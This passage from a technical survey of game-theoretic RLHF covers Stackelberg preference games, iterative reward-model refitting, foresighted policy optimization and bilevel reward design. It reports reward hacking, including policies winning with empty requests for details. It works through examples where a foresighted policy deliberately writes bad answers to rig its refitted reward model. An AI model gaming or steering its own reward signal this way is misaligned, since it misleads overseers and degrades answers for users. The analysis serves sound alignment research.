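Write $\pi(y\mid x)$ for the leader and $\omega(y'\mid x,y)$ for the follower, whose reply $y'$ depends on both the prompt and the leader's answer. Each has its own reference policy and its own penalty for leaving it:

$$\max_\pi\min_\omega\;\mathbb E_x\Big[\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[\mathbb E_{y'\sim\omega}\,\mathcal P(y\succ y'\mid x)+\tau_F D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\omega\|\omega_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]-\tau_L D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big].$$

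As in Nash learning, each policy's penalty counts in the other's favour.

If both coefficients are positive and the reference policies give every response some probability, there is exactly one solution. The proof works backwards from the follower. Once the answer $y$ is on the table, the follower faces an ordinary KL-penalized problem in which the reward is the probability of beating $y$, and the solution is

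$$\omega^*(y'\mid x,y)\propto\omega_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x,y)\,\exp\big(\mathcal P(y'\succ y\mid x)/\tau_F\big).$$

This reply does not depend on how often the leader gives the answer $y$. Each answer therefore has a fixed value to the leader, whose problem also becomes an ordinary KL-penalized one. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, derived the leader's policy:

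$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{-V(x,y)/\tau_L},\qquad V(x,y)=\tau_F\log\sum_{y'}\omega_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x,y)\,e^{\mathcal P(y'\succ y\mid x)/\tau_F}.$$

The formula in the original proof leaves out the follower's KL cost, though the solution is unique with or without it. $V$ is a soft maximum, close to the win rate of the strongest possible reply when $\tau_F$ is small and to the average win rate of the follower's reference policy when $\tau_F$ is large. The follower's penalty therefore determines how strong an opponent the leader prepares for.

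In the earlier example, 80% of people prefer A to B, the reference policies give each answer half the time, and both coefficients are 0.1. The leader gives A 95% of the time, as the Nash policy does. Taking turns makes no difference here because A's win rate is 30 percentage points higher than B's whichever answer the follower gives.

Without penalties, there is always a deterministic solution. The follower has a strongest reply to every answer, and the leader picks an answer that does best against its strongest reply:

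$$y^*\in\arg\max_y\min_{y'}\mathcal P(y\succ y'\mid x).$$

Mixing answers can't help because it only averages their values. If there is a Condorcet winner, the leader gives it and the follower can do no better than repeat it. The Nash policy gives the same answer, so the two methods differ only when there is no Condorcet winner.

### A cycle with three groups

Suppose three equally large groups of annotators rank three answers. The first group ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Two thirds of the annotators then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

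| Win rate of | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| **B** | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| **C** | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The Nash policy gives each answer a third of the time. Each column averages one half, so this policy wins half its comparisons against any opponent that can't see its answer. But a follower that can see the answer replies to A with C, to B with A, and to C with B, and wins two thirds of the time. Against this follower, the leader wins one third of the time whichever answer or mixture of answers it chooses.

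With unequal groups of 40%, 35% and 25%, the leader always gives A, which wins 40% of comparisons with its strongest rival. The Nash policy gives A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. Pásztor and colleagues consider the leader's deterministic answer an advantage in applications that need consistency, but that answer can change abruptly. If the shares shift to 37%, 38% and 25%, the leader switches from always giving A to always giving B, while no probability in the Nash policy changes by more than six percentage points.

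Voting theorists call the leader's rule minimax, since it picks the option whose worst defeat is smallest. That option may lose to all the others. Suppose the groups are equal again and we add an answer D, which 45% of each group rank first and 55% rank last. D loses to A, B and C by 55 to 45, but each of those loses to another of the three by two to one. The leader therefore always writes D, while the Nash policy never does. The follower would replace D with A, B or C, so the leader's rule harms only the first answer.

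### Seeing the answer or only the probabilities

In a textbook Stackelberg game, as Conitzer describes it, the follower sees only the leader's probabilities. Every reply to the even mixture would then tie, and the leader would win half its comparisons. For a single prompt without penalties,

$$\max_y\min_{y'}\mathcal P(y\succ y')\;\le\;\max_\pi\min_{y'}\mathcal P(\pi\succ y')=\tfrac12.$$

The left side is the leader's value when the follower sees the answer, and the right side is its value when the follower sees only the probabilities. The two sides are equal exactly when some answer loses to no other.

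The distinction also matters outside constant-sum games. If the policy in the inspection game could see which outputs the grader was going to audit, the grader would have to audit everything, and its payoff would be 3 instead of nearly 3.5.

The leader loses in the cycle because the follower's reply can depend on the leader's actual answer, not because the leader has to commit first. Formenti and colleagues proved that the solution is also a Nash equilibrium between the leader's policy and the follower's complete rule for replying. Even if the follower published its rule in advance ("reply C to A, A to B, and B to C"), the leader would still get one third.

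### Asking for another answer

The main practical claim is that the follower lets users improve an answer without further training. Preference models describe a population rather than an individual user. Suppose a user in the first group in the cycle wants answer A. Two independent draws from the Nash policy include A 56% of the time, and three draws include it 70% of the time. If the leader starts at random and the follower then replies to each previous answer, the first two answers include A 67% of the time, and the first three always include it.

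This advantage comes from never repeating an answer within the cycle, so it disappears if there is a Condorcet winner. Once the sequence reaches that answer, a follower without a KL penalty repeats it forever, which doesn't help a user in the minority who dislikes it.

Pásztor and colleagues tested repeated sampling with small models. They scored answers on five attributes, such as helpfulness and brevity, and for each attribute compared the best of $N$ answers with the best of $N$ from the untrained model. Going from one answer to five raised their method's average preference rate from 74% to 77%, while a Nash-trained model stayed at about 72%. A model trained with RLHF fell from 59% to 34%, because it had learned to give the same refusal to discuss politics every time.

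Answers can be refined repeatedly without a leader that anticipates the follower. In *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, Koriyama and Liang (2026) start from the reference policy and repeatedly apply essentially the follower's formula, so each answer depends only on the one before. They proved that the distribution of answers converges geometrically. When preferences are close to what a single score could express, the first step gives approximately the RLHF policy, and the second captures most of the correction for cycles.

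### Training the two policies

The training algorithm, StackelbergGDA, moves the leader's policy up the gradient of the objective and the follower's policy down it. The follower takes larger steps, so it stays close to its best reply while the leader changes slowly. For language models, one network plays both roles. As follower, it receives the original prompt, the leader's answer and the instruction "Improve the previous answer!" Each update needs two sampled responses per prompt and one comparison.

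Pásztor and colleagues expect sequential play to be more stable than simultaneous play because the follower is given the leader's answer, and the best reply to that answer never changes. In their preprint, they also said that simultaneous play can hinder convergence, but they dropped this remark from the conference version. Their convergence guarantee is weaker than those for Nash learning because it covers only the average of all the policies produced during training. They left open whether the final policy converges.

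Formenti and colleagues settled that question for a related algorithm that uses multiplicative updates. With step sizes $\eta_L$ and $\eta_F$ satisfying $\eta_L\tau_L<\eta_F\tau_F\le1$, the bound on the leader's distance from equilibrium is multiplied by $1-\eta_L\tau_L$ each round, and the bound on the follower's by $1-\eta_F\tau_F$. The theorem requires a table of every possible response, so it does not cover neural networks. They also trained language models on a different leader–follower game, about disagreement between preference models. Training was very sensitive to the learning rates and often became unstable until they gradually raised the follower's rate relative to the leader's. This counts against the general claim that taking turns makes training stable.

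### Results from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters

For the main comparison, Pásztor and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. They built the preference model from HelpSteer2, a set of 11,826 dialogues that people rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They fitted one reward model per attribute, counting lower complexity and verbosity as better, and combined the five models' votes on each pair of answers. The votes produced cycles on 57% of the prompts they checked, so the setting suits a method designed to handle them. The baselines were RLOO, a standard RLHF algorithm, and the practical version of Nash-MD.

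| Win rate | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader against the untrained model** | 73% | 71% | 68% |
| **Follower against the untrained model** | 80% | 81% | 82% |
| **Leader against RLOO** | 61% | 69% | 66% |
| **Follower against RLOO** | 66% | 83% | 80% |
| **Leader against Nash-MD** | 50% | 38% | 36% |
| **Follower against Nash-MD** | 59% | 51% | 49% |

The leader ties with the Nash policy at the smallest size and clearly loses at the two larger ones. At those larger sizes, the follower only ties with the Nash policy, even though it has a first draft to work from. Pásztor and colleagues suggest that longer training or a different balance between the two roles would help the leader. The preference model that supplied the training signal also produced these win rates, so they measure how well each method optimizes that model rather than how much people like the answers.

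Formenti and colleagues found the opposite ranking with a separate AI judge. They retrained both methods on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with a different preference model and much shorter training, and the judge preferred the Stackelberg leader to the Nash policy 54.9% of the time. The two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the reversal to the judge alone.

The follower also improved answers from models it had not trained with. At 0.5 billion parameters, its revisions beat the untrained model's answers 80% of the time, RLOO's answers 67% of the time and Nash-MD's 60% of the time. The Nash-trained model, given the same instruction to improve its own answers, succeeded only 49% of the time, so the skill seems to come from training rather than from the prompt. The paper's abstract calls this transfer "across model families", but all the models in the test derive from the same Qwen2.5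 base.

The largest experiment started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and used a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge during training. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares answers, the length-corrected win rate rose from 9% to 35% for the leader and 45% for the follower. A model trained from the same starting point with direct preference optimization, a simpler method that learns from a fixed set of comparisons, scored 33%. Without the length correction, that model scored higher than the follower, 40% to 34%. The follower also got worse at following explicit instructions, such as length limits, scoring 62% on the IFEval benchmark, compared with 67% for the starting model and 72% for the leader. The starting model showed a similar drop when it played the follower's role, possibly because of the longer prompt.

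### The preference model stays fixed

In one of the 1.5-billion-parameter runs, the policies clearly exploited the reward. With equal weight on the two roles, the leader and the follower both beat the untrained model 85% of the time, the highest scores of any setting at that size, by answering every prompt with a short, empty message asking for more details. They had learned to win on brevity and simplicity, two of the five attributes. Pásztor and colleagues report the run as evidence that the algorithm optimizes its objective well, even though the answers were undesirable.

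The follower could not correct this because its reward came from the same preference model. Without penalties, an exploit helps the leader only if it does well against every possible reply, because the leader's value depends on its worst comparison. This protects the leader from isolated errors in the preference model, but not the follower, which needs only one reply that the model overrates against the answer it has just seen. Users get that reply when they ask for a revision. If an exploit beats every other response according to the model, it is a Condorcet winner, and both policies produce it.

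As in Nash learning, the preference model in this game is a fixed table of payoffs, so there is no grader that anticipates the policy, despite the name "Stackelberg". Pásztor and colleagues do not claim that taking turns corrects errors in that table. They list the need for a well-specified and representative preference model as a key limitation of their method.

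## Third view: the policy leads and the reward model is retrained in response

In both games between policies, the preference model stays fixed, so training cannot correct its errors. Many developers do correct their reward models, using *iterative RLHF*. They sample responses from the current policy, collect new labels on them, refit the reward model and train the policy again. *CoRe* (2026), a method for video generators, argues for refitting. When its developers trained a generator against a fixed reward model, the reward rose while image quality fell. Within a few hundred updates, the generator was producing videos unlike any in the reward model's training data, and all of them scored highly. The developers attribute the failure more to this gap in the training data than to general inaccuracy in the reward model.

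If developers train the reward model nearly to convergence between policy updates, it best-responds to the policy's recent outputs, which makes the policy the leader in a Stackelberg game. The game is general-sum because the reward model's loss depends only on its prediction error, not on how highly it scores the policy.

### Early versions

Makar-Limanov and colleagues proposed STA-RLHF in 2024. Cai and colleagues describe it as a method that uses nested optimization to search for this game's equilibrium, with the reward model's fitting problem inside the policy's optimization problem.

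In the same year, Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play with Adversarial Critic*, kept the policy as leader but changed what the follower is after. Their critic chooses a reward function $f$ that minimizes

$$\underbrace{\tfrac1n\sum_j \big[f(x_j,y_j)-f(x_j,y_j')\big]}_{\text{policy's lead over the reference}}\;+\;\lambda\cdot\underbrace{\big(\text{negative log-likelihood of the recorded choices}\big)}_{\text{misfit to the data}}.$$

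The critic assigns the policy the lowest reward that the existing comparisons allow. The method collects no new labels, so the critic can score an unfamiliar response pessimistically, but there is no way to check whether the response is good. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) likewise train a policy, as leader, against the worst preference distribution within a set distance of the data. Both methods are closer to worst-case training than to retraining the reward model.

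### Deriving the steering term

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, worked out what a policy would optimize if its training took the next refit into account. Let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters and $\phi$ the reward model's. The two objectives are

$$J(\theta,\phi)=\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),\qquad L(\theta,\phi)=\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\ell(x,y;\phi)\big]+\Omega(\phi).$$

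The policy maximizes $J$ and the reward model minimizes $L$, where $\Omega$ is a regularizer that keeps the parameters moderate. In the simplest version, labelers report the true utility $U(x,y)$ of each response, and $\ell$ is half the squared error, $\tfrac12(r_\phi-U)^2$. The average in $L$ runs over the policy's own responses, so changing $\theta$ changes the data and therefore the best fit $\phi^*(\theta)$. The leader's real objective is $F(\theta)=J(\theta,\phi^*(\theta))$, and by the chain rule

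$$\nabla_\theta F^\top=\nabla_\theta J^\top+(\nabla_\phi J)^\top\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}.$$

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. To find $d\phi^*/d\theta$, note that the loss has zero slope at the best fit, so $\nabla_\phi L(\theta,\phi^*(\theta))=0$ for every $\theta$. Differentiating this equation gives

$$H\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}+\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}L=0,\qquad H=\nabla^2_{\phi\phi}L.$$

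Solving for the derivative and substituting it gives

$$\nabla_\theta F^\top=\underbrace{\nabla_\theta J^\top}_{\text{ordinary policy gradient}}\;\underbrace{-\,(\nabla_\phi J)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}L}_{\text{parameter steering}}.$$

The Hessian $H$ measures how sharply the reward model's loss curves in each direction. In directions where the loss is nearly flat, a small change in the data moves the parameters a long way, so the policy has more influence over them.

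A tool from robust statistics, the *influence function*, makes the second term easier to read. If one response gets a little extra weight $\varepsilon$ in the training data, the fitted parameters move by about $\varepsilon\,\mathcal I(x,y)$, with

$$\mathcal I(x,y)=-H^{-1}\nabla_\phi\ell(x,y;\phi^*).$$

Gauthier and colleagues proved that the steering term has the same form as a policy gradient, with a different reward. A policy that anticipates the refit therefore behaves as if each response earned an *implicit effective reward*:

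$$\tilde r(x,y)=r_{\phi^*}(x,y)+\big\langle\bar g,\,\mathcal I(x,y)\big\rangle,\qquad \bar g=\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\phi r_{\phi^*}(x,y)\big].$$

The vector $\bar g$ is the direction in the reward model's parameter space that raises the policy's average score fastest. A response gets a bonus if training the reward model on it moves the parameters in that direction, and a penalty if it moves them the other way.

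### Alignment collapse

Standard algorithms such as PPO omit the steering term. Gauthier and colleagues argue that this causes *alignment collapse*, in which the policy exploits the reward model's blind spots and retraining on the results reinforces the errors. "Reinforces" seems too strong if the labels are truthful, because retraining would then lower the scores of overrated responses. They also give a more plausible mechanism, in which, by the time the reward model has been corrected in one region, the policy has moved to another that the data don't cover.

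In one case that has been analyzed exactly, a response is a vector $y$, the reward model scores it as $w^\top y$, and the true utility is a bell-shaped function that peaks at a target. A penalty of $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|y\|^2$ on distance from the origin replaces the KL penalty. In each round, the policy plays its best response to the current scores, $y=w/\beta$, and the reward model takes one gradient step that moves its score for that response towards the true utility. The step only lengthens or shortens $w$, so the policy stays on the line where it started. For small enough learning rates and suitable starting conditions, the policy moves outward along the line and settles beyond the line's best point.

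Suppose the starting direction is exactly right. With a peak height of 10 and the other values from a related simulation, the target is 3.46 from the origin. The policy passes it and stops at 4.99, where its true utility is only about 5. A policy that maximized true utility minus the penalty for moving would stop at 3.35, where its true utility would be 9.96. Apart from a tiny effect of weight decay, the reward model's prediction at the stopping point is correct. But its slope is wrong, since it predicts that utility would rise if the policy went further, when true utility is already falling. Checking the reward model's accuracy on the policy's current responses would not reveal this problem.

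### A correction that can be computed

Gauthier and colleagues propose to add the missing term back, scaled by a coefficient $\gamma$, and call the method *foresighted policy optimization* (FPO). The exact term requires inverting a matrix with as many rows as the reward model has parameters, so they approximate it. They replace $H$ with the identity matrix, replace the average direction $\bar g$ with the gradient of the response's own score, and use the current parameters instead of the fully refitted ones. With squared error, $\nabla_\phi\ell=(r_\phi-U)\nabla_\phi r_\phi$, and the correction becomes

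$$\tilde{\mathcal R}(x,y)=\big\langle\nabla_\phi r_\phi,\,-\nabla_\phi\ell\big\rangle=-\big(r_\phi(x,y)-U(x,y)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\big\|^2.$$

This version always penalizes an overrated response and rewards an underrated one. The adjustment is larger where the score is more sensitive to the parameters.

The formula contains $U$, the quantity that the reward model is supposed to estimate. Developers who could look up the true utility of every candidate response would have little use for a reward model. Gauthier and colleagues therefore estimate the correction from the reward model's own history. After one gradient step of size $\eta$ on a response, its score changes by approximately

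$$\big\langle\nabla_\phi r_\phi,\,\Delta\phi\big\rangle=\eta\,\tilde{\mathcal R}(x,y),\qquad\text{where }\Delta\phi=-\eta\,\nabla_\phi\ell\text{ is the step}.$$

The difference between a response's scores under two successive reward model checkpoints is thus proportional to the correction. If the latest update lowered the score, the response was probably overrated, and the policy should discount it further. The derivation assumes that the update trained on that same response, but in practice the estimate is applied to new candidates, which were not in the data used for the last update.

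For comparisons, the reward model's overconfidence replaces $r_\phi-U$. This overconfidence is the probability the model assigns to the policy's response beating a reference response, minus the true probability. The checkpoint method estimates it from the change in the gap between the two responses' scores.

### Results in simulation

The main simulation has a ten-dimensional response space, with true utility again peaking at 10. The reward model is a small neural network with two layers of 32 units. In each of 4,000 rounds, the policy takes 15 gradient steps, and the reward model then trains on a buffer of the 50 most recent samples, five of them new. Without the correction, the policy approaches the peak and then drifts away. It converges to the peak when the correction, which here uses the true utility, is included. This pattern holds across five random seeds.

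Two ablations show that the collapse can also be reduced without foresight. Enlarging the reward model's layers from 32 to 256 units largely eliminated it. Increasing the buffer from 1 to 500 samples did not reliably help, but keeping every past sample brought the uncorrected policy close to the optimum. The collapse therefore depends on a reward model that is too small to represent the true utility or is retrained without its older data.

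Experiments with language models also suggest that retraining does not usually cause collapse. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and mostly 70-million-parameter reward models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the human labelers. After one round, policies that moved far from the starting model had negative true scores. After four rounds, policies at the same distance kept positive scores, though none of them anticipated the refits. Pooling the data from all rounds worked best, in line with the ablation. Some overoptimization remained, and gains shrank after the third round. Restarting the policy from the supervised model each round was most reliable, because policies that had overoptimized early often failed to recover.

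Recovery can also be slow. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) examines how RLHF amplifies a bias already present in the preference data. Its experiment added new GPT-4.1 rankings to the data in every round and restarted the policy from the initial model. The bias grew as quickly in the second and third rounds as in the first. Its growth slowed in the fourth round, and the bias was largely suppressed in the fifth, though response quality fell somewhat.

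### Results with a language model

To test FPO on text, Gauthier and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for 500 iterations. In each iteration, the policy generates eight candidate responses to one prompt. The algorithm adds the correction, if there is one, to each response's score and trains the policy to make the highest-scoring response more likely. It then updates the last layer of the reward model, using a comparison between the chosen response and a reference response from a frozen copy of Llama. After training, the policies answered the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, judged the answers in pairs that didn't show which policy had written each one.

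| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Oracle-aware correction against standard RLHF** | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| **Oracle-free correction against standard RLHF** | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| **Oracle-aware against oracle-free** | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The oracle-free version, the one developers could use, had a small advantage (one-sided $p=0.029$) in a single training run. Its estimate of the reward model's overconfidence had the right sign about 93% of the time. Both versions scored about the same as standard RLHF on general-knowledge tests.

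The "true utility" in this experiment makes the larger result hard to interpret. It is five minus the average surprise per token that a frozen Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct assigns to the response, kept within set limits. The policy started from the same model, so a response scores well if the starting model was likely to write it. The oracle-aware correction may therefore act partly like an extra KL penalty. The evaluation compared only the three trained policies, so it doesn't show whether any of them improved on the starting model.

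The judge's instructions to punish confident false statements also favored caution. In the paper's sample answers to a question about which common vaccines permanently modify DNA, the oracle-aware policy declined to answer, while the other two correctly said that none do.

### When does foresight become manipulation?

The exact steering term rewards any response that moves the reward model towards higher average scores. Gauthier and colleagues note that samples earn a bonus if they push the reward model towards overestimating their own reward, but they also describe the optimal leader as naturally self-correcting. Whether it is self-correcting depends on how the reward model fits its data.

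In the favorable case, labels are truthful, the loss is squared error, and the reward model's output includes a constant that training can adjust without any regularization. At the best fit, the average error on the training data is then zero, since otherwise shifting the constant would reduce the loss. The training data are the policy's own responses, so the policy's average score equals its average true utility:

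$$F(\theta)=\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[U(x,y)\big]-\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The leader's objective is exactly what the designers want, minus the KL penalty, even if the reward model is too simple to represent $U$. The steering term equals $U-r$, which cancels the reward model's error on every response. Gauthier and colleagues' claim is correct here, and for a stronger reason than the one they give.

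Without the free constant, foresight can do harm even though every label is truthful. Suppose the reward model is $r=wz$, with one feature $z$ and one adjustable weight $w$. A good answer has $z=1$ and a true utility of 1. A terrible answer has $z=-1$ and a true utility of $-4$. If the policy writes only good answers, the best fit is $w=1$ and the policy scores 1. If it writes the terrible answer with probability $q$, the reward model has to account for the very low labels and can do so only by increasing the weight, to $w=1+3q$. The policy's average score is then

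$$(1+3q)(1-2q)=1+q-6q^2,$$

which is highest at $q=\tfrac1{12}$. The leader writes a terrible answer one time in twelve because this inflates the scores of its good ones. Its average score rises from 1 to 1.04 while the true average falls from 1 to 0.58.

A policy trained with either the ordinary gradient or the tractable correction would always write the good answer here. The reward model overrates the terrible answer, giving it $-1$ instead of $-4$ when $w=1$, so the tractable correction penalizes it, while the exact term gives it a bonus of 3. They differ because the tractable correction replaces $\bar g$ with the response's own gradient, which removes the incentive to write one response in order to raise the scores of others. FPO's experimental results are therefore evidence for penalizing overrated responses, but they don't show that a fully foresighted leader would behave well.

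Adding a free constant to the reward model removes the incentive in this example, but most language-model pipelines fit rewards to comparisons, where a constant cancels out and so has no effect. Suppose the good answer is worth 0.5 more than a reference answer with $z=0$, the terrible one is worth 4 less, and labelers' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. The leader again gains by writing the terrible answer, now about 10% of the time, which raises its average score from 0.5 to 0.525.

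Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) studied the general problem in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. They call a learning process *unriggable* if the policy cannot change the expected learned reward function, and *uninfluenceable* if facts about the environment alone determine what is learned. In their example, a child chooses between two careers by asking a parent, knowing that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Reward is easier to earn as a banker, so the child asks the mother and learns nothing from her answer. They also proved that in a riggable process, an agent may accept a guaranteed loss under every reward function it is considering in order to influence which one it learns. The terrible answers are similar, since they score badly at every positive weight and benefit the policy only through the refit.

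A reward model flexible enough to match $U$ on every response would be uninfluenceable, because any policy that gives every response some probability would lead to the same fit. The steering term would then be zero. Foresight matters only when the policy can affect what the reward model learns, and the policy may then use it to correct the reward model's errors or to exploit them. For agents that take many steps, *MONA* (2025) instead recommends optimizing over a short horizon, so that training doesn't reward setting up an exploit for later. It warns that an agent can still set one up by accident. MONA's horizon covers steps within a task rather than rounds of retraining, but its concern about foresight applies to both.

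### Labels, curvature and a reward model that stops changing

The analysis above assumes that the labels are truthful. If labelers overrate flattering responses, the label replaces $U$ throughout the derivation, and in the favorable case a foresighted policy maximizes the average label exactly. The policy then exploits the labelers instead of the reward model, and retraining doesn't prevent this because the new data contains the same mistake.

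The assumption also explains why letting the policy lead looks harmless here but did so much damage in the inspection game. Auditing took resources in that game, and a policy that led could exploit half the time without triggering an audit. Here the reward model gets a correct label for every response without spending resources. In prover–verifier games, where the policy argues for a claim that the grader has to check, letting the policy lead is harmful.

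The gradient formula also requires a strongly convex loss, which curves upward in every direction, so that the best fit is unique and changes smoothly with the data. Gauthier and colleagues computed the Hessian at 81 checkpoints of the ten-dimensional simulation and found downward curvature in some direction at every one. The tractable correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the correction that uses the inverse Hessian, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96. This agreement supports the approximation but not the formula it approximates, because the reward model has not reached a best fit at a point where the loss curves downward.

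The convexity requirement applies to whichever player follows. Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, studied the reverse order, in which the reward designer leads and the policy follows. A policy's expected reward isn't convex either, so they avoided the inverse Hessian and instead penalized the leader's objective whenever the follower fell short of its best response. The equality between the policy's average score and its average true utility requires less, since it needs only a well-fitted constant.

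Even in the favorable case, the equilibrium depends on the refits continuing. In the one-dimensional example, a fully foresighted policy stops at 3.35, close to the target. The reward model fitted to that policy has a slope of about 3, so if developers froze it and continued ordinary training, the policy would move out to a distance of nearly 15, where the true utility is almost zero. The frozen reward is hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense. The prospect of another round of truthful labels keeps the policy in place, but only if training takes that prospect into account.

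## Fourth view: the grader commits first and anticipates the policy

A policy that leads behaves well only if its training accounts for the next refit. Designers can instead choose a reward knowing that the policy will optimize it, which makes the grader the leader and the policy the follower.

In this view, designers should judge a reward by the behavior it induces, which accuracy on past data can predict poorly. Suppose half of the reference policy's answers are good, with a true utility of 1. Nearly all the rest are empty, with a utility of 0, and one in 10,000 is an exploit, with a utility of −5. One reward model scores good answers 1, empty answers 0 and exploits 2. It is exactly right on 99.99% of the data, but a policy that maximizes its score always writes the exploit. Another reward model scores good answers 3 and the other two types 0. Its mean squared error is about 400 times as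 large, but a policy that maximizes its score always writes a good answer.

The designers' problem has two levels. With $\phi$ for the reward's parameters and $U$ for the true utility, it is

$$\max_\phi\;\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\phi}\big[U(x,y)\big]\quad\text{where}\quad \pi_\phi\in\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

If designers could compute $U$ for every response, they could use it as the reward, at least without a KL penalty (with one, the best reward usually differs from $U$). The two-level problem matters when they can't, for example when they can pay experts to review a sample of a finished policy's work but not to score every response during training.

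### PARL and the cost of anticipation

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, gave what they believe is the first statement of RLHF as a two-level problem. Their upper level maximizes $\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\phi}[u_\phi(y)]$, where $u_\phi$ is the designer's evaluation of the policy's output, plus an optional regularizer. Changing $\phi$ changes the evaluation directly and also changes which outputs there are to evaluate. With $\theta^*$ for the best-responding policy's parameters and $J$ for its expected reward, the gradient is

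$$\mathbb E\big[\nabla_\phi u_\phi(y)\big]^\top-\;\mathbb E\big[u_\phi(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\theta^*}(y)\big]^\top\big(\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}J\big)^{-1}\nabla^2_{\theta\phi}J.$$

Ordinary iterative RLHF uses only the first term. The second term has the same structure as the steering term in the previous section, but with the players' roles exchanged, so computing it now requires inverting a matrix with as many rows as the policy has parameters.

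To make this inverse well defined, Chakraborty and colleagues assume that the policy has a unique best response and that no eigenvalue of the matrix is close to zero. In each round, their algorithm takes several policy-gradient steps and then one step on the reward. They prove that, with exact derivatives, the average squared gradient over $T$ rounds shrinks in proportion to $1/T$. The algorithm therefore approaches a reward that small changes no longer improve, but which may not be the best one.

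The experiments used simulated robots that walk, open doors and press buttons. A program with access to the true reward gave feedback in place of human judges. The method performed nearly as well as training on the true reward and needed up to 63% fewer samples than earlier methods. At the same stage of training, it had learned to open a door, while PEBBLE, a baseline, was stuck.

In PARL's version of RLHF, however, the upper-level objective $u_\phi$ is the log-likelihood of human comparisons between pairs of the policy's own outputs, rather than the true objective. The leader can therefore do better both by predicting these comparisons well and by inducing comparisons that are easier to predict. Suppose a policy with $\tau=1$ chooses between a good and a bad answer, the reference policy gives each half the time, and the good one is worth 4 points more on the Bradley–Terry scale. An accurate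 reward would lead the policy to write the bad answer 2% of the time. Most comparisons would then be between two identical good answers, so the winner would be random and no reward could predict it. The leader does better by shrinking the difference in reward to about 1.2, because the policy then writes the bad answer 23% of the time and more of the comparisons have a predictable winner. Putting $U$ at the upper level would remove this incentive.

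Later work has mostly tried to avoid the second derivatives. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning with Applications* (2026) explains that estimating them from samples of an agent's behavior is prohibitively expensive. The penalty that Shen and colleagues use instead is

$$\lambda\,\big[\max_{\pi}J(\pi,\phi)-J(\pi_\theta,\phi)\big],$$

which is zero only if the policy best-responds. It lets them optimize $\theta$ and $\phi$ together with first derivatives alone. The cost reappears in $\lambda$, because guaranteeing half the shortfall requires doubling $\lambda$, which roughly doubles the number of iterations. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) proves that an approximate version of the two-level gradient still leads to a stationary point. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate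 Lower-Level Responses* (2026) extends the approach to policies that must stay within a safety budget, with designers fitting both the reward and the safety cost to human preferences.

### What commitment is worth

Von Stengel and Zamir proved that the leader's advantage over Nash equilibria extends to *correlated* equilibria, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player. The gain can come from committing to an action that would never make sense otherwise. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, give this example, with the leader's payoff first:

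| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays a** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Leader plays b** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The leader gets a higher payoff from action a than from b whatever the follower does, so the only Nash equilibrium is (a, c), where the leader gets 1. If the leader commits to b, the follower switches to d and the leader gets 2. If the leader commits to playing a and b with equal probability, the follower is indifferent between c and d, and the leader gets 2.5 on average if the follower plays d.

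Korzhyk and colleagues studied games in which a defender allocates guards to targets and an attacker chooses one target. Los Angeles airport and the US Federal Air Marshals have used the Stackelberg version of this model to plan patrols. A defender who doesn't know whether the attacker has watched the patrols may not know whether to play a Stackelberg or a Nash strategy. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that the choice often doesn't matter. If a guard who can protect a set of targets can also protect any part of that set, every Stackelberg strategy for the defender is also a Nash strategy.

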